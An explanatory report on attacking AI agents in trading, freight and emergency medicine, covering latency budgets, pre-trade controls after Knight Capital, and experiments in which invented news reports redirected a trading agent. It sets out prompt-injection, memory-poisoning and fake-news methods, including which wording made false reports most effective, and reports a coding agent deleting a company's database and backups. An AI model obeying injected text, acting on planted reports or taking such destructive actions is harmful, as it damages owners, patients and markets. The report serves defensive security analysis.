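# Security risks of AI agents in trading, logistics and emergency medicine, and how time limits constrain the defences

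## What it means to compromise an agent, and what a latency budget is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model reads inputs, decides what to do, and acts through tools such as an order system or a medical record. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its text to a person who may or may not act on it, an agent places the order itself. The US broker Robinhood counted more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents trading in them by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Other agents book freight, order inventory and advise on patients who need urgent care.

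An attacker who gains influence over an agent in these fields can do damage before anyone reviews its actions, so operators want checks. But checks take time, and delay also does damage in a falling market or a resuscitation room.

### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agent as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For example, a firm that arranges trucks for shippers might run a freight agent that reads emails from carriers, a feed of loads and prices, and a weather service. Its prompt, the standing text that the operator writes, sets which routes to serve, what rate to accept and when to ask a dispatcher. Its memory holds notes from earlier jobs, for instance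 that a certain carrier runs late on Fridays.

On each turn, the model receives all of this as text and either answers or calls a tool, such as one that books a truck. The tool's reply returns to the model as more text, and the loop repeats. Other software then reads the result. For example, a warehouse agent schedules a loading dock, and a payment agent settles the invoice.

Agents are vulnerable because instructions and outside material both reach them as text. In principle, the developer's instructions outrank the operator's, the operator's outrank the user's, and outside material ranks last. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, finds that most agents in practice treat outside material as highly trustworthy, and traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this reversal. Chu worked alone in classifying the 116 papers, so the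 exact counts deserve some caution, but the mechanism is easy to see in the freight agent, where a carrier's email and the operator's rules reach the model through the same channel.

### Four ways in

Compromising an agent means gaining influence over what it does through its inputs, instructions, memory, tools or accounts. Four routes matter most here.

In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in the agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction. Suppose a carrier's email to the freight agent ends with a line in white type stating that dispatch policy has changed and that pickup numbers may be sent without a call back. If the agent complies, the attacker has changed the agent's rules without editing the operator's prompt.

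Information injection gives an agent false information without giving it any instruction. For example, an attacker posts that the chief executive of a listed company is under arrest, and a trading agent with orders to sell on bad news sells the company's shares. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, define the attack as one in which the agent acts on false evidence without breaking any of its own rules. A filter for suspicious commands does not catch the post because it contains no command. A stricter prompt does not help much either, since an agent that ignored such reports would also miss the true ones. Wang and Saxena conclude that a defender cannot tell a fake report from a real one of the same form by the wording alone, and must look at where the report came from or at the state of the agent's own market.

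In memory poisoning, the harm can come long after the attack. For example, a hospital agent that keeps notes on suppliers' leaflets might read a forged one and record that a sedative now comes at half the old strength. It could then retrieve the note three weeks later, in another conversation, and recommend double the volume. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted text could make assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories that take effect later. Chu explains that such attacks are hard to catch because planting the memory looks like an ordinary write, using it looks like an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Attempts already occur outside the laboratory, though with more modest aims. Microsoft (2026) found companies using links with pre-filled prompts to influence which sources AI assistants remember and recommend.

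An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to manipulate its model. Agents log in to other services with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. Someone who copies the freight agent's token can book loads in the firm's name without involving the agent. Filters on the agent's inputs won't detect this, and the bookings will appear in the logs under a trusted identity.

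Whichever route the attacker takes, the damage can spread beyond the component first compromised. The same guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose outputs other agents have come to trust. An attacker compromises one minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's broad permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a software-security project, also treats goal hijacking, identity abuse and memory poisoning as separate risks. The separation matters in practice because, as Chu argues, a defence that reads only one part of an agent cannot detect an attack that sits wholly in another part. This is close to true by definition, but it means an attacker can evade such a defence by targeting a part it does not read. Evidence about which defence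 stops which attack is limited. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard from 98 sources and found a direct test for only 278.

### The latency budget

Let T be the latest moment at which an action is still useful, counted from the event that calls for it, and let A be the time the agent itself needs to decide. The latency budget is what remains for checks:

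B = T − A

If an agent must act within ten seconds and takes seven to decide, it has a latency budget, B, of three seconds for inline checks, which are controls that must finish before the action goes ahead. An inline check fits only if its tail latency, the delay in the slowest few per cent of cases, is below B. P95 is the delay that 95 runs in 100 stay within, and P99 is the delay that 99 stay within. In *Parallax* (2026), one check by a language model took 2.1 seconds at the median but 4.8 seconds at P99, so a designer who looked only at the median would wrongly approve it for a three-second budget.

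Some software designers use "latency budget" for a less strict limit. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets its budget as a fixed share of the host application's response time, so that users do not notice a slowdown, and aims for under 100 milliseconds at P90. Overrunning B is more serious because it makes the action worthless or harmful, rather than just irritating a user. A P90 target also leaves the slowest tenth of cases unconstrained.

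The three fields differ enormously in T.

| Field | Action | Latest useful time, by order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | React to a price shock | Under a tenth of a millisecond |
| Daily trading | React to a price shock | Ten seconds |
| Freight | Accept a load or release a truck | Minutes to hours |
| Emergency medicine | Treat a patient in immediate danger | Seconds to minutes |

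The trading rows are based on Wang and Saxena, while the freight and medical rows are rough assumptions for orientation. B can also be negative. Wang and Saxena give a figure of over 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, which leaves no time to check its response to a shock. When B is negative, the remedy is a fast path, which is a fixed safety response, such as freezing orders, that runs without waiting for a language model.

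When an inline check does not fit the latency budget, a check can still run in parallel with the action or after it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, combines a gate that can block an action before it starts, a monitor that can interrupt it, and an auditor that runs afterwards and can only prevent the next one. Which of these a check resembles depends on what counts as the action. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) copies an agent's stream of events to a guard while the agent works, and the guard gives a verdict before the final reply reaches the user. That check is inline for a chatbot, but it can be too late for a trading agent, where the harmful step is the order, which may have gone out several tool calls before the reply.

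Another time limit starts after an action. Besanson calls it the reversibility window: the time in which someone can still undo the action before the cost of doing so mounts. If no human reviewer can answer within that window, Besanson's design refuses the action. This is sensible for a purchase order, and the worked example suspends any order over €50,000 for up to 600 seconds (both figures are chosen settings). But refusing assumes that doing nothing is safe, which can be false for an urgent drug order.

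### The cost of a late stop, and the test for a check

If a compromised agent does harm at a steady rate r, the loss before someone stops it is

L = r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent loses $2,000 a second through bad orders. A monitor notices after 30 seconds, a manager takes four minutes to decide, and cancelling the orders takes ten seconds. The loss is 280 × $2,000, or $560,000. Letting the monitor trigger the stop by itself removes the four minutes and cuts the loss to $80,000. A kill switch, a control that stops an agent or cancels its pending actions at once, shortens only the cancellation time, so a faster one would save at most $20,000 here. A hard limit instead reduces the rate of loss. It is a cap on size, loss or dose that ordinary code enforces and the model cannot override. The formula breaks down when one irreversible action does all the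 harm, because the whole loss then occurs at the start.

An inline check that catches the attack avoids L. Whether it is worth having depends on what it costs on all the days without an attack. It pays if

p·D·L > c·d + f·H

where p is the chance that a given action is an attack, D the share of attacks that the check detects, c the cost of each second of delay, d the delay in seconds, f the share of legitimate actions that the check wrongly blocks, and H the cost of one such block. The approach is an old one in computer security. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) recommended minimising expected cost instead of the number of errors, since a missed intrusion costs far more than a false alarm, and *Removable Defects* (2026) sets the threshold for escalating an agent's action by the ratio of those two costs. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds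 a price for looking further: the agent should gather more evidence only when the evidence is worth its cost.

This example applies a check that takes two seconds to a market order, a freight booking and an urgent drug order, and assumes that it fits the budget in all three. Two seconds is realistic, since the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) added 1.57 seconds to each step. The rest of the numbers are invented. One action in 10,000 is an attack, and the check catches 80% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions. A successful attack causes a loss of 100,000, measured in dollars for the market order and the booking and in any consistent unit of harm for the patient. Each second of delay causes a loss of 20 for the market order, 0.001 for the booking and 0.01 for the drug order. A false block causes a loss of 100, 50 and 2,000 respectively.

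| Per action | Market order | Freight booking | Urgent drug order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided, p·D·L | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of delay, c·d | 40 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Cost of false blocks, f·H | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Does the check pay? | No | Yes | No |

The delay makes the check not worth running on the market order. A hard limit that ran in a millisecond would be worth using there even if it caught only slightly more than a tenth of attacks. For the drug order, the two-second delay hardly matters, but false blocks leave a patient waiting while someone finds out why the order stopped. If a clinician could override the block quickly, so that H fell from 2,000 to 200, the same check would be worth running.

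The test has three weaknesses. An attacker chooses where to strike, so p rises wherever checks are loose. L covers only one agent, although many agents may read the same false report. And an expected-cost rule permits any disaster that is rare enough. Besanson demonstrates this last point with a calculation. Suppose a forbidden action brings a gain G with probability 1 − ε and a violation with penalty M otherwise. The action looks better than doing nothing whenever (1 − ε)G − εM > 0, or ε < G/(G + M). However large the penalty, a small enough ε satisfies this. Harms that an operator will never accept should therefore be subject to a hard limit, whatever the result of the expected-cost calculation.

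### Two meanings of "high speed"

People call these settings high-speed for two reasons. One is that conditions can change faster than the agent can process them, as when prices collapse while a model is still generating its analysis. B is then negative, and only a fast path or a hard limit can respond in time.

In other cases the agent acts faster than people can review its actions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports one such case at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in a single call, causing a 30-hour outage. The deletion was the agent's mistake, not the result of an attack. Car rental had no nine-second deadline, so delaying that call for an inline check would have done almost no harm.

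Requiring a person to approve every action does not solve this. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), agents take roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds per action, so a reviewer who needs two minutes for each falls behind at once. Reviewers also tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second case, the reviewer is clicking without reading by the three-hundredth routine approval, and a malicious action gets through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and notes that it can exist unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

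Queues make it worse, because waits grow steeply as reviewers approach full load. Besanson models this with a standard queueing formula. If one reviewer needs an average of two minutes per request and 24 requests an hour arrive at random, the average wait before review begins is eight minutes, and about three requests in ten wait longer than ten minutes. At 28.5 requests an hour, the average wait is 38 minutes. Making a guard slightly more cautious sends more requests to review, and can therefore push most of them past the ten-minute window in Besanson's purchasing example.

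*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. It recommends requiring human decisions only at specific points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This suits freight, where a dispatcher can review the few bookings that matter. It helps less in trading, where an agent can act too fast for a person to check each action before it takes effect, and a second language model can't do the checking either if the agent is already too slow for its market.

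## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of faulty orders, and the checks that brokers must run

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. No AI or attacker was involved, but the case shows how much damage software with permission to trade can do before people stop it. Regulators already require brokers to run checks against this kind of failure, and those checks are fast enough for trading. They sit between whatever decides on an order and the exchange, so they work the same way when an AI agent makes the decision.

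### How the fault unfolded

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The router still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that tracked the shares traded and stopped the code once the parent order was filled. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything activated the old code, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

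In 2012 Knight updated its order router for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag activated the new function on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

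The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Some early orders had reached the router, and an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, and Power Peg started sending child orders in rapid sequence. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not send this information to the router. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. As a result, the flag on incoming orders activated Power Peg on those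 servers too.

The 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying the findings.

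### Where the 45 minutes went

Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's $460 million loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is r, the rate of loss in the earlier formula. The actual rate probably rose when the attempted fix spread the fault to the other servers, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got out of its positions.

According to the SEC, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was happening and what to do. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so a faster kill switch would have helped very little.

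An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion of positions, long and short together, in 2,700 seconds, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace the account would have passed its limit in under a second, and enforcing the limit would have held the loss to about $140,000. A firm might reasonably find $2 million too tight for an account that held several kinds of position, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million.

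### What the US rule requires before an order goes out

The law already required Knight to have such a limit. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and most of its requirements had applied to Knight since July 2011. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 17*, part of the online edition of the federal code.

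The rule covers any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets customers do so through its connection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold, or if they look like mistakes. Orders can look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range, either singly or over a short period, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must also block trading in securities that a customer may not trade, restrict its systems to people and accounts it has approved, and send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

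Knight had controls of most of these kinds, but each had a gap that the faulty orders passed through.

| Control at Knight | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders in the systems that fed the router | The fault was in the router, after these checks |
| Cap on an order's price, 9.5% from the best quoted price | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
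| Position limits for some accounts and trading groups | No firm-wide capital threshold blocked new orders, and the limits ignored orders still waiting to trade |
| A screen showing positions after each trade | It raised no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy |

A cap on the size of each order would not have helped either, because the average trade was an ordinary size, only about 100 shares. The number of trades was abnormal, at nearly 19,000 for each parent order. The SEC pointed out that Knight lacked a simple control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

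Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. Its compliance reviews confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

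For AI agents, the most useful part of the rule may be the requirement that, with narrow exceptions, the financial checks be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Neither a customer's trading software nor an attacker who has taken it over can then raise the software's credit limit. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without going through any of the broker's checks. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, explains in *Market Access* that the rule effectively prohibits this "naked" access. FINRA also lists a malicious act, alongside computer and human error, as a possible cause of a rapid series of bad trades.

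Some brokers still do not fully comply. In *Market Access Rule* (December 2025), the regulator FINRA reports that some brokers set unreasonable thresholds, exempted some order types from price checks, or changed limits during the day without adequate approval procedures. Others used several separate control systems and never added up a customer's activity across them. An attacker could exploit this by spreading orders over several connections and staying under the limit on each.

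### What RTS 6 adds in the European Union

The EU's counterpart, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The US rule mostly leaves the choice of controls to the broker, but RTS 6 specifies them. A firm must check every order against a price collar, a maximum value and a maximum size before sending it, and must cap the number of messages it sends to the market. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, whether or not it has traded.

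RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the throttle disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is close to what Knight needed, because Power Peg repeated one action thousands of times and a throttle can stop repeated actions before anyone has found the cause.

Under the heading of "kill functionality", RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue, and to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. Knight's router would still have kept generating new orders until someone shut it down. RTS 6 covers shutdown separately, requiring that a firm can do it without creating disorderly trading. Cancelling orders also does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to close out the positions it had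 built up by the time the router was shut down.

The deadlines in RTS 6 vary with the kind of control:

| Control | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Price, size, value and message limits | Before the order enters the market |
| Real-time alerts about unexpected trading | Within five seconds of the event |
| Action after an alert | "As soon as possible" |
| Alerts about possible market manipulation | The start of the next trading day, or its end if people process them by hand |

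At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds of faulty orders would have cost about $850,000, which the firm could easily have survived. But the five-second deadline applies only to detecting the fault, and Knight lost most of its money while people were deciding what to do. The regulation sets no time limit for that decision. Automatic controls, such as the throttle and the pre-trade limits, therefore protect firms the most.

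Other articles deal with how faults like Knight's get into a system. A person designated by senior management must review each material change to the live trading system. Before deploying an algorithm, firms must limit how many instruments the algorithm may trade, what orders it may send and how many venues it may use. Every year they must test their systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, the kind of test that might have exposed Knight's lagging position screen. They must also run annual penetration tests and restrict who has critical access to their systems. These last two duties address attackers directly, but they protect the firm's computers and accounts and do not stop an agent with valid access from relying on a false report.

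In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a supervisory briefing on how firms should apply these rules. The briefing followed a review that regulators began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that practices differed and were "not always robust". The briefing isn't binding, but it shows what supervisors expect.

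One of ESMA's recommendations addresses Knight's failure almost exactly. A firm that splits a parent order should check the running total of the child orders as well as the size of each, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who may override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot get round it by changing the settings or splitting the order into smaller pieces. The distinction matters more when the trader is a language model, because a soft block that asks for the order to be re-entered gives a person time to notice a mistake, but a compromised agent can just re-enter the order.

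RTS 6 and the directive behind it define algorithmic trading in a way that covers most trading agents, although ESMA acknowledges that neither text specifically addresses AI. The definition includes any system in which a computer sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. It excludes an assistant that only suggests an investment, provided no algorithm carries out the trade. ESMA also asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they set their limits.

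### Why the checks take microseconds

Pre-trade checks are fast because they only compare numbers. Suppose a customer places an order to buy 500 shares at $20.40, and the last price was $20.00. The broker's system has already calculated that the highest acceptable price is $21.00, so the price passes. The maximum size is 1,000 shares, so the size passes too. The order is worth $10,200, and the customer's open positions and waiting orders already total $9,995,000 against a cap of $10 million. The order would bring the total to $10,005,200, so the system rejects it.

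Checking an order takes a few comparisons, one multiplication and one addition, on figures already in memory. An ordinary processor can do the arithmetic in well under a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and most of the delay comes from moving the order in and out. To shorten that delay, trading firms often put the checks on a programmable chip in the network path. The chip can compare price, size and exposure at the same time, and can start while the order message is still arriving. A language model needs billions of calculations to process the text for a check. The two-second check in *Parallax* takes about two million times as long as a one-microsecond check.

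Firm-wide limits are harder to enforce at this speed because several servers may be drawing on the same limit. If each server has to get the current total from a central computer, every order is delayed. A broker can avoid this by dividing the limit among the servers in advance. For example, a firm with eight servers and a $100 million limit could give each server $12.5 million and move unused amounts between them every few seconds. Each server can then check orders locally and the total can't exceed the limit, but a busy server may reject good orders while another has not used all of its share.

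Microseconds matter to these firms because they race each other. When news or a price change makes a quote out of date, some firms try to trade against it while the firm that posted it tries to cancel it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, measured such races using message records from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary market data, these records include failed attempts, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, the paper found about one race per minute in each stock, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. An average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). But races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and the paper estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

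A firm whose checks take 10 microseconds longer than its rivals' would therefore lose many races. This gives firms a commercial reason to cut checks. A legal requirement helps because no broker can gain an advantage by leaving out checks that every broker must run, so they compete on running the same checks faster. The pressure applies only to firms in these races. For an AI agent that takes several seconds to choose a trade, a fixed check adds no noticeable delay.

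### What a fixed limit cannot catch

Knight's fault was conspicuous because its system traded continuously, with no regard for price or purpose. Almost any enforced limit on its total position would have stopped it. An attacker who controls a trading agent can be less conspicuous. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a false report leads it to sell $50,000 of a company's shares. The order has the same size, price and account as one the agent might have placed after a true report. A size limit checks only those details, so it would allow both orders.

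The limit caps the possible loss. If the agent can buy no more than $200,000 of shares in a day, an attacker cannot make it lose more than $200,000 on that day's purchases, however convincing the deception. But the limit has to be high enough to allow the largest trade the owner might legitimately want, and an attacker can use the full amount. A tighter limit reduces the possible loss but causes more false halts.

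The limits that brokers must enforce exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. A credit threshold can stop customers from spending more than they have, but still let them lose all of it. An owner who wants to lose less has to set a lower limit and enforce it outside the model. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic trading-agent designs and found that none enforced a stop-loss (an automatic exit after a set loss) or a position limit outside the language model. None of the releases could send orders to a market, so anyone who connects one to a broker has to add these limits as well as the connection.

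Limits on individual accounts also offer little protection when many agents act together. If Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts each sold $10,000 of the same stock after the same false report, every order could pass its own checks while the total reached $1.5 billion. In June 2026, a letter from Foster and Sherman (2026) and six other Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee warned the SEC that such herding could amplify market stress, especially when agents trade rapidly and at scale. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), they also asked whether existing securities laws are enough to regulate trading by AI agents, or whether Congress needs to act.

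## False news and trading agents: from the 2013 Associated Press tweet to experiments on language models

Position limits don't stop an agent from placing a normal-sized order because of a false report. False reports moved share prices long before language models could read them. Two hoaxes, in 2000 and 2013, show how little time there is to react. Brokers now let customers' AI agents trade on the same kinds of news, and researchers have measured how often invented stories change what these agents do.

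### Two hoaxes

In August 2000, Mark Jakob was losing money on Emulex, a Californian technology company. He had sold 3,000 of its shares short at about $80, betting on a fall, but the price had risen above $113. According to the SEC (2000), Jakob then pretended to act for Emulex and emailed Internet Wire, a press-release distributor where he had recently worked, asking it to issue a release stating that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate a profit as a loss.

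Internet Wire issued the false press release about Emulex at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August, and a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43, which reduced the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. The shares resumed trading later that day and closed at $105.75.

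Shareholders who sold near the bottom lost more than half their money, while those who kept their shares lost nothing. Jakob made over $241,000 by closing his short position and buying shares before the price recovered. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

The release was public for 43 minutes before the headline appeared, long enough for a journalist to phone Emulex. An agent that reads press releases directly could have sold at 9:30. Several news organisations later republished the same release, so checking several outlets at that point would not have helped the agent much.

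On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the hack followed phishing attempts on AP's corporate network. The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m., according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). It set off a three-minute plunge that briefly erased $136.5 billion of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. That figure comes from Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Oil prices and US government bond yields also fell.

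The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the tweet. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time the tweet had about 4,000 retweets. Memmott (2013) reported for NPR that by 1:45 p.m. the Dow Jones index was about 1% above the previous day's close. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported President Bashar al-Assad.

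DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false message never appeared on AP's news wire, the service that other media use for their reporting. A trader who subscribed to the wire could have checked it within seconds and found a reason to doubt the tweet. But a missing story proves little in the first moments of a real emergency, because genuine news can also reach one channel before another.

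Neither hoax involved a language model. It's unclear how much of the selling in 2013 came from software that read the tweet, rather than from people who read it or programs that reacted to falling prices. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers there were.

### Agents in retail accounts

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated brokerage accounts. The Information reported just over 70,000 of these accounts in early July. In September there were 150,000, or about one customer in 185. According to Robinhood (2026), the agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which is roughly 200 times per account. Most of these uses are presumably requests for data rather than orders. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agents for their customers' portfolios.

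Connecting an outside agent takes some technical skill. In September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, which it will offer to millions of users with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers will also be able to buy extra data feeds for their agents, including one for $8 a month that tracks emerging stories in social-media chatter about thousands of US stocks. Such a feed could bring an agent useful early news, but it also gives anyone with a social-media account a possible way to influence what the agent reads.

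Robinhood's agents can reach only the money in a dedicated account, which limits the loss as a cap would. By default, the customer also approves each trade. Approval is less reliable against false news, because a customer who sees only the agent's summary of an invented scandal has the same reason to sell as the agent had. It also gives no protection once the customer turns it off so that the agent can trade overnight.

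### An attacker who can only post

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested what an attacker much weaker than the AP hackers could achieve. Their attacker can only post text on public channels that an agent reads, such as X or Reddit, and can't see the agent's prompt or model, take over a major news outlet, or trade.

The agent in the experiment follows price trends and consists of about 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each decision it receives prices, technical indicators, its current position, its buying power and a block of news. It answers buy, sell or hold, and gives a number of shares. Wang and Saxena chose a small model because it is cheap and quick, and they expect retail customers to use similar models.

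They first recorded the agent's decision for each stock on genuine inputs. They then added an invented item to the news and ran the agent again, ten times in the main test. An attack counts as a success if it changes the action or the number of shares, so the attack success rate is

ASR = (runs in which the decision changed) / (all runs with the invented item)

The decision never changed in 150 runs without an invented news item, which rules out randomness in the model as an explanation. The experiments covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions in total.

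The main test compared five techniques, which Wang and Saxena call vectors.

| Technique | What the invented text contains | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact poisoning | One concrete piece of breaking news | 79% |
| Structured signal | A panel of made-up technical indicators | 65% |
| Coordinated sources | One conclusion, attributed to several sources | 62% |
| Selective evidence | A few chosen indicators, with advice to rely only on them | 53% |
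| Sentiment narrative | A claim that opinion on the stock has turned, without facts | 51% |

False news succeeded 62% of the time on average. Prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or false claims of authority, succeeded only 14% of the time. A quarter of the injections tried to misuse tools, which the agent didn't have. Excluding those injections, the rate was 16%. Wang and Saxena argue that the gap exists because a command to abandon the trading policy conflicts with the agent's goal, while news of a scandal is the kind of evidence the agent is supposed to use under that policy.

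Two short reports, one announcing a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, were the most effective. Each changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of stocks affected runs from 78% to 100%.

Wang and Saxena also sorted invented reports into seven types of event. Regulatory and legal news succeeded most often (67%), followed by news about executives, insiders and short sellers (64%), corporate actions such as mergers (58%), events in the options market (54%), economic and political news (49%), earnings and analyst reports (46%), and vague stories about momentum or doom (26%). Success rates also varied widely within types. Among regulatory reports, a rumour about export controls succeeded 87% of the time and a report of an SEC investigation 29%.

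The attacks changed 543 decisions in this test, and in 87% of them the new action matched the direction the attacker intended. Most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent changed to a hold after bad news.

### What the success rate depends on

A false report's success depended more on wording that made it look credible than on what it claimed. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the alleged event was the same. Marking a report as unconfirmed cut the rate by 60% to 80%. The exact drops are less certain than the main results because these tests used each report on only one stock, with five runs per version. But the tests suggest that the agent reacted to reports that read like breaking news and had no means of checking whether they were true.

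The success of an attack also depended on what the agent was already planning to do. A made-up panel of indicators changed its decision 91% of the time when it was going to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was going to buy, since the real indicators in its input already supported buying. Fact poisoning worked 69% of the time when the agent was going to hold and 100% of the time when it was going to buy.

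The success rate of zero against an agent that already owned the stock is misleading. The agent was already about to sell on its genuine inputs, so a false report that also led it to sell counted as no change. The same measure probably makes good news look more effective than bad in the tests by event, because a positive report could lead an agent to buy, while a negative one often left an agent with no shares doing nothing, as before.

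A cautious trading policy lowered the attacks' average success rate from 70% in the agent's aggressive mode to 28% in its conservative mode. In conservative mode, the attacks never worked on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but they still worked 70% of the time on the two it had planned to buy.

The agent checked which company a report was about. When Wang and Saxena reused a report about one company in a test on another, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each target. Adding as many as 240 other headlines made no difference to the strongest attack. However, those headlines were general market commentary, and a genuine story contradicting the false one might have had more effect.

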